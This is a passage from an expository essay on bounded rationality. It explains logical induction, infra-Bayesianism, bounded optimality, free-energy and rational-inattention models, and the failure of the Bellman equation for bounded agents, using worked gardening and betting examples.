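*Logical Induction* drops the requirement that beliefs be coherent at any particular time and instead requires that they improve with thought. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price on day $n$ is the agent's probability for the sentence on that day. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them, for example every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters by day $n$. The agent has to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

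Traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, and its computing time on day $n$ may grow no faster than a polynomial in $n$. To value a trader's holdings, let $T_i$ be its trades on day $i$, and let $W$ be any way of calling sentences true or false that the theorems published by day $n$ have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

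$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ not ruled out by day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its possible losses stay limited and its possible gains don't. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader never risks more than $10. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing, so this market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. Suppose two sentences are both unprovable, but there is a proof that at least one is true. Ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

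Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which prevents a paradox. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. If orders change continuously, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

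This is a weaker version of the argument that a coherent agent can't be made to lose money for certain. If an agent has ordinary uncertainty about a digit of π, a bookmaker can exploit it just by knowing that digit. Here, the bookmaker's strategy has to run in polynomial time, and one lucky win doesn't count as exploitation.

### What logical induction guarantees, and when

The criterion implies, among other things, that each sentence's price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high. It also implies that the prices are coherent in the limit, with every theorem at $1.

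Theorems can also have high prices before they are proved. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches $1, even if proving the theorems takes far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who insisted on rigour but came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them. If no efficient program can predict the decimal digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share after another and make about 5 cents on each, on average. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one way for an agent to predict an unfamiliar program, for example to judge whether an opponent will cooperate.

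Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion by describing one. On day $n$, the program does the following:

1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
2. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$.
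3. It searches through all possible lists of prices until it finds one at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

To check a single list of prices in the last step, the program goes through every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. With 300 sentences, that is up to $2^{300}$ combinations, as many as the worlds the textbook Bayesian agent would have to list. The program also enumerates the traders and the possible prices.

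The proof also allows the market to correct mistakes extremely slowly. The large trader can gain less than $1 over all time, and the other traders inside it can lose at most $2, so the $k$th trader with budget $b$ can gain at most $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the 100th trader with a budget of $1, this limit is about $8 \times 10^{30}$. The market could fail to correct the mistake this trader has spotted until the trader had made that much. Most useful traders would come far later on the list than the 100th.

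A better algorithm might learn faster, but no algorithm comes with a general deadline for learning theorems. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price would stay above 90 cents, another for 99 cents, and so on. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines. A theorem would meet every deadline, and any other sentence would eventually miss one, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems, so none can calculate the deadlines. *ARCHES* also points out that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation an agent needs for a given task.

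Logical induction shows that an agent can hold sensible beliefs about unproved facts without being omniscient, but it gives almost no guidance on what an agent should believe after an hour's thought.

### Testing decisions instead of beliefs

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, and using its prices to choose them can leave errors uncorrected. If the prices wrongly predict that an action will go badly, the agent will never take that action, so it will never get the evidence that would correct them.

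Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by judging only the rewards an agent really receives. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
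- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises in those tests must grow without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment or a ticket on a new, distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least as high in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate can't stay below 0.49 either. The same holds for every other number below 0.5. Since the estimates also can't be too high, the agent has to earn the larger of 0.5 and the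 sure payment on average. So in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it must take the ticket when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when that is above 0.5.

An agent can meet the conditions by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winning hypothesis determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again. The auction takes only slightly more time than the hypotheses are allowed, and far less than searching through all possible prices.

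Learning can still be very slow. In the example Oesterheld and colleagues give, the $i$th hypothesis receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. From its allowance alone, the 1,000th hypothesis would need about $e^{500{,}000}$ rounds to accumulate enough for a bid of 0.5. Learning would be faster with other allowances, but the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the limit, so the agent may bet badly on π for any finite length of time.

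The theory also covers a case in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. An agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a box, which contains a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5 and is empty otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the 0.5, the box would contain 1 and it should take the box, but if it knew it would take the box, the box would be empty and it should take the 0.5. An agent that learns from the rewards it receives finds the box empty every time it opens it, and learns to take the 0.5.

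Such an agent has no probabilities that need to be coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger versions of their conditions could imply the coherence that logical inductors reach.

### When every hypothesis is false

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his head the whole game and every other game it might be. Emmy's head is part of the world she is trying to understand, so she can't store a detailed model of all of it, let alone of every way it might be. The true world is therefore probably not among her hypotheses.

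This weakens the reasons for wanting to be Bayesian, but Emmy can still be Bayesian by the behavioural definition. Wentworth and Lorell's agent that believes it lives in the Game of Life qualifies, although nearly all its predictions are wrong.

One reassuring result survives. Suppose a forecast that gave probability $p$ to what happened costs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so that good forecasts cost little. If an agent gives a hypothesis prior probability $w$ and updates by Bayes' rule, its total cost never exceeds that hypothesis's total cost by more than

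$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

bits, whatever happens and whether or not any hypothesis is true. With a prior of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits over the agent's whole life.

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is false. For independent observations, and under some technical conditions, the agent becomes certain of the hypotheses $h$ that minimise

$$D(h) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{h(x)}$$

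where $p$ gives the true probabilities. This is the average number of extra bits per observation that forecasting with $h$ costs.

Suppose a wetter garden gets rain on 55% of nights, and its gardener considers only two hypotheses, 30% and 65%. Their distances from the truth are 0.19 and 0.03 bits, so the gardener settles on 65%. If the gardener starts with even odds, 100 nights with 55 rainy ones bring the odds to more than 80,000 to 1 in favour of 65%. The gardener must decide whether to water the vegetable bed before looking outside. Leaving it unwatered seems to be worth 6.5, against 6 for watering, so the gardener leaves it, but this is actually worth only 5.5. The gardener's total forecasting loss will never exceed that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. Yet the gardener loses half a unit of utility per day on average, and further evidence only strengthens the belief behind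 the mistake. A gardener who believed the less accurate hypothesis, 30%, would water the bed and do better.

Beliefs may also never settle. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time, which are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. A lead of ten heads is common after 100 tosses, and it makes the odds 59,049 to 1. Later, tails will be ahead by as much and the agent will be just as confident in 25%, and its beliefs will keep swinging between the two forever.

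*Embedded Agency* adds that the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and that it may misjudge latent variables and causes. The same problem affects an agent that puts a prior on mathematics and updates on each new proof. No computable prior is consistent with all of arithmetic, so every hypothesis the agent can use is wrong somewhere, and its beliefs can swing wildly as it sees new proofs.

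### Small worlds

Savage conceded in *The Foundations of Statistics* that nobody could plan even a picnic by comparing every possible policy for the rest of their life. He therefore proposed applying the theory to a "small world", a simplified model in which each state stands for a large set of states of the full, "grand" world. The garden with eight worlds is a small world in this sense.

A small world can be accurate. "It rained" is true or false whatever else happened that night, and a model in which rain falls on 40% of nights can be exactly right about rain. But the consequences in a small world are still uncertain prospects in the grand world. For example, the value of a moist garden bed may depend on slugs, next week's weather and the price of tomatoes.

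Leaving facts out of a small world can distort the probabilities. Suppose a garden centre halves its prices after rainy nights, so that a voucher buys twice as much. A gardener who gives rain a probability of 0.40 can choose to receive a voucher if it rains or the same voucher if it doesn't. Betting on rain is worth 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 and betting against it is worth 0.60 × 1 = 0.6, so the gardener bets on rain, and would do so for a voucher of any size. In a small world that leaves out the garden centre's prices, these choices satisfy Savage's postulates, but the probability of rain that fits them is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57 instead of 0.40.

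The gardener still chooses correctly, but 0.57 is not the gardener's belief. This is the ambiguity between probability and utility again, and nobody can detect it from inside the small world. Savage saw that a small world may give the wrong probabilities, but he had no general way to choose one that gives correct probabilities.

### Sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with worlds that are not among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, replace each single probability distribution with a convex set of them, which means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The agent then judges each action by its worst expected result over the set $C$, and picks

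$$\arg\max_a \; \min_{p \in C} \; E_p[U(a)]$$

In the wetter garden, a hypothesis might specify only that the probability of rain each night is between 30% and 65%. Leaving the bed unwatered could be worth as little as 0.30 × 10 = 3, while watering is worth 6, so the agent waters. That is the right choice if the true probability is 55%. It is also safe if the probability changes from night to night in a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent, since every such pattern within the range fits the hypothesis. An agent smaller than the world can therefore be right about part of it and leave the rest open. But if rain fell on 65% of nights, this caution would lose the agent an average of half a unit a day until it had learned enough to narrow the range.

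Worst-case choice gives up Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose there is fog on 30% of nights, and every other night is either rainy or clear, in unknown proportions. The agent chooses between bets that pay 10:

| Bet pays 10 if the night is | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|
| foggy | 3 |
| rainy | 0 |
| foggy or clear | 3 |
| rainy or clear | 7 |

The agent prefers betting on fog to betting on rain, but prefers "rainy or clear" to "foggy or clear". Adding the same prize for clear weather to both bets should not change which one the agent prefers, according to the sure-thing principle. No single probability for rain fits both choices, so the agent isn't Bayesian even by the behavioural definition. Daniel Ellsberg described the same pattern in 1961 with coloured balls in an urn, and many people find both choices reasonable.

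Updating also becomes harder. Suppose the agent will win 10 anyway if the night is clear, and otherwise has to bet on fog or rain. Its best plan is to bet on rain, which guarantees 7 on average. It then learns that the night was not clear. If it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the probability of fog lies between 0.3 and 1 and that of rain between 0 and 0.7, so it abandons its plan and bets on fog. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by having the agent keep track of what it would have won in the cases that did not occur, which here is the 10 for a clear night. With that included, rain remains the better bet.

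### How far compression helps

Wentworth and Lorell respond to the problem of size by arguing that a short program can describe a large world if the world has enough structure, as in their factorial example. If the laws of physics are simple, a description of the true world might be short too.

Compression does not help with the problem of logical omniscience. The digits of π are highly compressible, since a few lines of code can generate all of them, but the 10^100th digit is still infeasible to compute.

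The model helps more with realizability, but mostly by turning it into the problem of unproved logical facts. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent smaller than the world could know the true physics and starting conditions but couldn't work out most of their consequences. To update by Bayes' rule, the agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes its observations, which requires running the hypothesis as a program or finding a shortcut. An agent that ran a complete simulation of its own world would also have to simulate itself running the simulation. So the agent may have the true hypothesis in memory but be unable to use it.

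The agent also has to find the right program. Kosoy and Appel point out that the laws of physics don't specify where an agent is in the universe or how physical states translate into what it sees, so the agent needs extra rules for both. They consider the reply that these rules can't take very many bits, so an agent that gives more weight to shorter programs should learn them after a modest number of mistakes. The bound on total forecasting error supports this reply, as long as the agent only has to forecast.

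Acting can take far longer to learn than forecasting. In Kosoy and Appel's example, an agent is rewarded only when it enters the right password. A ten-digit password takes about 33 bits to describe, but finding it may take ten billion attempts. They add that even a rare wrong forecast can matter a lot.

Every agent predicts badly in some compressible worlds. Suppose an engineer wires the sprinkler to the agent's forecast, so that it runs tonight exactly when the agent gives less than a 50% probability to its running. Describing this setup takes little more space than the agent's program. The agent never gives more than 50% to what happens, so its log loss is at least one bit every night. It could add the correct description of the sprinkler to its hypotheses, but to get a prediction from that description it would first need to know its own forecast. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument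 of this kind against the possibility of a universal learning machine.

Compression therefore works best where the world doesn't respond to the agent and the structure that makes a model short also makes it quick to run. Rain, for example, doesn't depend on a gardener's forecast. But a goalkeeper who has studied a footballer's earlier penalties can respond to how that footballer tends to kick.

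## Can the cost of thinking be built into the Bayesian model?

An agent that can't work out everything its beliefs imply has to stop thinking at some point and act. Savage wondered whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking. One way is to look for the best program a given machine can run. Another is to penalise the agent for departing from its habits, and a third is to let it acquire information at a cost and then use it as a Bayesian.

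### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian keep the expected-utility formula but use it to choose a program instead of an action. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $p(E)$ the probability that the agent will face environment $E$, and $V(l, M, E)$ the utility of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$ there. A bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_E p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

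Thinking needs no separate price here, because a slow program acts late and gets worse results.

In one of their examples, a machine has three rules for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 units of utility on average, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. When the deadline comes, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished. If the deadline is always at 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second rule alone. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the programs compare as follows:

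| Program | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 7-second rule | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| 5-second rule | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2-second rule, then 7-second rule | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 |

The best programs never use the most accurate rule, although an agent that could compute instantly always would.

For machines this simple, Russell and Subramanian can find the best sequence of $n$ rules in about $n^3$ steps or fewer, if the deadline follows a uniform or exponential distribution. They also simulated a mail sorter that had to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrived. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

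The exact optimum is out of reach for more complicated machines, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, modelled on the way complexity theory ignores constant factors. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

Here $V^*$ is the lowest utility across all environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster (or given $k$ times the memory). Given a faster machine, the program can match any rival in the worst case.

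Under this standard, a designer doesn't need to know the deadline in advance. The machine can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. To match a program designed for a deadline of $t$ seconds, it has to finish a program designed for at least $t$ seconds. The first such program takes less than $2t$ seconds, and all the programs up to and including it take less than $4t$ together, so a machine four times as fast finishes in time. With the three rules above, this means running the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule, which takes 2.75 seconds on the faster machine and gives an average utility of 0.55.

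### A price on departing from habit

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the cost into the objective itself. Their agent has a default policy $Q$, which gives the probability of each action before the agent deliberates. Deliberation changes these probabilities to $P$, and the agent chooses $P$ to maximise

$$F[P] = \sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

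The first sum is expected utility. The second, called relative entropy, measures how far $P$ is from the default, and is zero if the two are the same. The number $\alpha$, called the inverse temperature, is high if deliberation takes few resources. The objective is named after free energy, an expression of the same form in physics.

To find the best $P$, define

$$P^*(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$$

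Solving this for $U(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$F[P] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log Z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{P^*(x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $P$. The last sum is the relative entropy between $P$ and $P^*$, which is never negative and is zero only if they are equal. The agent therefore does best by choosing $P = P^*$.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, the agent by default picks each with equal probability, and $\alpha = 2$. Then the agent takes the better action with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$.

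| Probability of the better action | Expected utility | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the default) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The agent approaches certainty that it will choose the better action as $\alpha$ grows, and returns to its default as $\alpha$ falls to zero. Between these extremes, the default still affects what it chooses. If the default were to take the worse action nine times in ten, the agent would take the better one only 45% of the time.

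The exponential rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and $e^{\alpha U(x)}$ in place of the likelihood. But an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would always take the better action. The free-energy agent mixes its actions because its objective, unlike expected utility, is nonlinear in the probabilities.

One program that follows the rule draws an action at random from the default and accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x) - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one with probability 0.135. It ends up choosing the better action 88% of the time, takes 1.8 draws on average, and never has to compare the two actions. Ortega and colleagues tried it on a million options. The number of draws doesn't depend on how many options there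 are, as long as the proportions of good and bad ones stay the same.

This avoids enumeration only if good options are fairly common. Suppose one option in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. With $\alpha = 2$, the program almost always returns a worthless option. Finding the good one half the time requires an $\alpha$ of about 13.8 and about 500,000 draws.

Ortega and colleagues justify the form of the cost by treating deliberation as a random search. They assume that the cost depends only on the probability of hitting the target, rises as that probability falls, and adds up over successive stages. The cost must then be proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. This is a strange way to measure time, since a search that takes 1,000 draws costs only three times as much as one that takes 10, but lasts 100 times as long if every draw takes the same time. The free-energy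 objective is therefore a better measure of how selective a choice is than of how long it takes.

### Buying information

In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims models an agent whose actions can depend on its observations only through a channel with a fixed capacity, so it can take in only a limited number of bits per second. The agent chooses what to use those bits for.

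Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), replace the fixed limit with a price. Their agent first decides what to find out, which can be anything at all, including a noisy signal about part of the state. It then updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The information costs

$$\lambda\,\big(H(\text{prior}) - E[H(\text{posterior})]\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$$

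where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price, this cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

Suppose the gardener has to decide whether to water the vegetable bed and can gather any evidence about last night's rain, with $\lambda = 2$. As before, the probability of rain is 0.40, watering is worth 6, and leaving the bed unwatered is worth 10 if it rained and 0 if it didn't.

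| What the gardener finds out | Average utility before the cost | Cost of information | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always water) | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Whether it rained, for certain | 7.60 | 1.35 | 6.25 |
| The best mixture of accuracy and cost | 7.17 | 0.71 | 6.46 |

With the best strategy, the gardener leaves the bed unwatered on a third of mornings, when the probability of rain is 0.96, and waters on the rest, when it is 0.13. There are only two posteriors because there are only two actions, and the agent never gathers information to distinguish situations in which it would act the same way. If $\lambda$ were about 6 or more, the gardener would gather no information and always water.

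Matějka and McKay proved that the agent's choices follow

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{P_0(a)\,e^{u(a,s)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P_0(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\lambda}}$$

where $P_0(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ on average over all states. This is the free-energy rule with $\alpha = 1/\lambda$, but here the default follows from the agent's beliefs and the price of information.

The difference matters when two options are duplicates. Under the free-energy rule with a uniform default, a commuter who considers a train and a red bus equally good takes the train half the time. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the commuter takes the train only a third of the time. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows that the two buses are equivalent ignores one of them, so the new bus does not change how often they take the train.

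A fixed limit on information and a penalty per bit can also lead to the same choices in a single problem. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) shows this for the free-energy objective. In the example with utilities of 1 and 0, a penalized agent with $\alpha = 2$ uses 0.47 bits and chooses the better action 88% of the time, as does an agent limited to 0.47 bits. If the utilities double to 2 and 0, the penalized agent chooses the better action 98% of the time, while the agent with the fixed limit stays at 88%.

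The Bayesian model can easily include the cost of information, since asking a question is an action and the utility function can account for its cost. Whether such an agent exactly matches the enumerating agent depends on what counts as an observation, because it responds perfectly to the evidence it has gathered but not to all the evidence it could have gathered.

Costly computation is harder to include, because rational inattention is more a theory of observing than of thinking. In it, the cost of an answer depends only on how much uncertainty the answer removes. If an agent gave the 10th and the 10^100th binary digits of π each even odds of being 0 or 1, both would cost the same to learn, though it could compute the 10th in an instant and probably never the 10^100th. Moreover, a coherent agent is already certain of both digits.

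### Two conditions on choices

An observer usually can't see what information an agent has acquired. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) shows how to recognise a rationally inattentive agent from its choices, whatever form its information costs take. The observer has to know the utilities and the probabilities of the states. For each decision problem $i$, the observer also records $P_i(a,s)$, the share of occasions on which the state is $s$ and the agent takes action $a$.

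Their first condition is called No Improving Action Switches. For every action $a$ that the agent takes and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_s P_i(a,s)\,u_i(a,s) \ge \sum_s P_i(a,s)\,u_i(b,s)$$

This means that the agent couldn't do better by always replacing one action with another. For example, suppose it rained on only half of the mornings when a gardener left the bed unwatered. Leaving it unwatered was worth 5 on average on those mornings, and watering would have been worth 6, so the gardener fails. If an agent passes, some private information would make all its choices optimal.

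The other condition, No Improving Attention Cycles, compares problems. Define

$$G_i(P_j) = \sum_a \max_b \sum_s P_j(a,s)\,u_i(b,s)$$

This is what the information revealed by the agent's choices in problem $j$ would be worth in problem $i$. For any sequence of problems from 1 to $J$, with $J+1$ standing for problem 1 again, the condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} G_j(P_j) \ge \sum_{j=1}^{J} G_j(P_{j+1})$$

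So the agent can't gain by moving its information around between problems.

Suppose two agents guess which of two equally likely states is true, sometimes for a prize of 1 and sometimes for a prize of 3. Each agent is right equally often in both states.

| | Right when the prize is 1 | Right when the prize is 3 | Action switches | Attention cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 90% | passes | passes |
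| Agent B | 90% | 70% | passes | fails |

Agent B earns 0.9 + 2.1 = 3.0 over the two problems. If it swapped the information it uses in them, it would earn 0.7 + 2.7 = 3.4 at the same total cost, so no cost function can explain its behaviour. Being right 90% of the time for the small prize is optimal only if raising accuracy from 70% to 90% costs at most 0.2, but being right 70% of the time for the large prize is optimal only if the same increase costs at least 0.6.

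By the same reasoning, the extra cost for agent A is between 0.2 and 0.6. We can therefore use an agent's choices to learn about its costs as well as to test whether the model fits.

Caplin and Dean proved that an agent passes both conditions exactly when some cost of information makes its choices optimal. The two conditions therefore define a bounded agent by its behaviour. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter condition for agents whose capacity is fixed. Swapping information between the two problems must not improve the result in either one, so in the guessing game the agent must be right equally often for both prizes. Agents A and B both fail this condition, as did people in most of the experiments Caplin and colleagues re-analysed.

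### Deciding how long to decide

In 1971 I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. If $U(\pi)$ is the utility of policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating it, the agent should maximise $U(\pi) - C(\pi)$. Ortega and colleagues object that this difference is just another utility function, $U'(\pi)$, which makes no allowance for the cost of maximising it. Subtracting that cost gives a further function with the same problem, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original decision.

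Their reply is to optimise the program rather than each act of deliberation. The agent just runs its program, so it doesn't have to decide how to decide. If a designer or evolution does the work of finding a good program once, the agent can use it in many decisions. Any machine with limited memory has a best program, whether or not anyone can find it.

Finding the best program may be hopeless. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory has roughly $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ possible programs. The computer scientist Sanmay Das objects that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent is typically intractable, and that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face. So this reply ends the regress in the definition of a rational bounded agent, but anyone who has to build one still faces it.

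A designer can still get close to the best program in simple cases. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that learns its rules from experience. If each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with the same running time, and the machine's estimate of each rule's quality is off by at most $\epsilon_q$, its program falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a brain or evolution.

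Ortega and colleagues answer the regress differently. In their account, the agent tries to maximise $U$ without considering the cost of deliberation. At some unpredictable point it runs out of time or energy and has to act on the best policy it has found so far. To an outside observer, it looks as if the agent had deliberately maximised $U - C$. The agent doesn't need to know $C$, so there is nothing further for it to optimise. But the observer must choose the cost function, and may be able to choose one that fits whatever the agent did.

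### Can a cost function explain anything?

Every policy maximises some objective, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge, and their own rule is easy to fit to a single decision. An agent that takes the worse of two actions 88% of the time, with utilities of 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 2$, maximises free energy if its default takes the better action only 1.8% of the time. An observer who is also free to choose the utilities can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, by setting

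$$U(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Rational inattention can also fit a wide range of behaviour if its costs are unrestricted. In many economic models, people add a random error to the value of each option and pick the option with the highest total. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given prior and a suitable information cost, rational inattention can produce the same choice probabilities as any model of this kind. An observer who sees only one decision problem can't test for attention cycles, because there is no second problem to exchange attention with.

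Agent B shows that the theory rules out some behaviour when the stakes vary. This holds only if the cost function stays the same while the utilities change, and if the observer knows those utilities. If B secretly cared more about the small prize, its choices might fit the theory.

More specific cost functions rule out more behaviour. With Matějka and McKay's entropy cost, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions in a state can't depend on what a third action would yield in that state. Suppose the red bus takes equally long in two states, as does the train, but a taxi is fast in one state and slow in the other. A commuter who uses the same information strategy in both states must then choose the bus and the train in the same ratio in both. The 2025 paper *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* describes choices that fit no attention cost but make sense if someone else decides what the agent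 gets to know. It also describes a test by Tommaso Denti (2022) for a narrower class of costs.

These replies answer the objection that the theory can explain anything, but only if an observer fixes the utilities and limits the costs in advance.

### Why the Bellman equation can fail

With unlimited computation, the best policy takes the best action in every state. The Bellman equation relies on this. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* argues that the best policy for a bounded agent may not have this property.

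The post's example uses SHA-3, a standard function that scrambles data in a way nobody knows how to reverse. An agent receives a random scrambled string of 512 bits and has to guess how many times the digit "e" appears in the original. A commenter pointed out that several originals can produce the same string, so the example works better with a function that gives every original a different result. 512 bits make 128 digits when written with the 16 digits from 0 to f, and about 8 of them should be an "e". (The post mistakenly says 32.) An agent that always guesses 8 is right about 14% of the time.

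In the post's example, the original contains ten. A short program could guess 10 for that string and 8 for every other, so the machine can take the best action in that state. The same is true of each of the other strings, but there are $2^{512}$ of them, and no machine can store an exception for more than a tiny fraction. The best program may well guess 8 every time, which is the wrong action in most states.

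Shared memory can have the same effect on a much smaller scale. Suppose a watering controller serves a vegetable bed and a flower bed equally often, but can store only one moisture threshold. The ideal threshold is 30% for the vegetables and 50% for the flowers. An error of 10 percentage points gives a loss of 1, and an error of 20 points gives a loss of 4. The best single threshold is 40%, which is ideal for neither bed but gives an average loss of 1. A threshold of 30% would be ideal for the vegetables, but would raise the average loss to 2.

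The Bellman equation assumes that an agent can improve its action in one state without changing what it does in any other, but an agent whose decisions share memory or computing time often can't. An action that looks like a mistake may therefore be part of the best program available, so an observer can't tell from a single action whether a program is bounded-optimal. Similarly, a program's stored values may appear to conflict with the Bellman equation even when no better program could run on the same machine.

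A version of the equation survives if each decision has its own cost and these costs add up. Ortega and colleagues extend free energy to sequences of decisions in this way. The agent still works backwards, but instead of the value of the best action it uses

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_a Q(a)\,e^{\alpha V(a)}$$

where $V(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$, including what comes later. In the example with utilities of 1 and 0, the value of reaching the decision is 0.72 instead of 1, because the agent will sometimes choose badly and has to pay for choosing well. This works because more deliberation in one state doesn't leave less for another. An agent with a single hour to plan its whole week can't treat its decisions as separate in this way.

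## Do people behave like Bayesian agents with limited resources?

A theory in which thinking takes time and effort should predict which mistakes people make, and psychologists have recorded many mistakes that can be used to test it. In the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told some people that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should be about (0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.4 times as high when engineers are the majority as when they are the minority, whatever the sketch contains. But the two sets of people gave nearly the same answers, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

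### Base rates and new evidence

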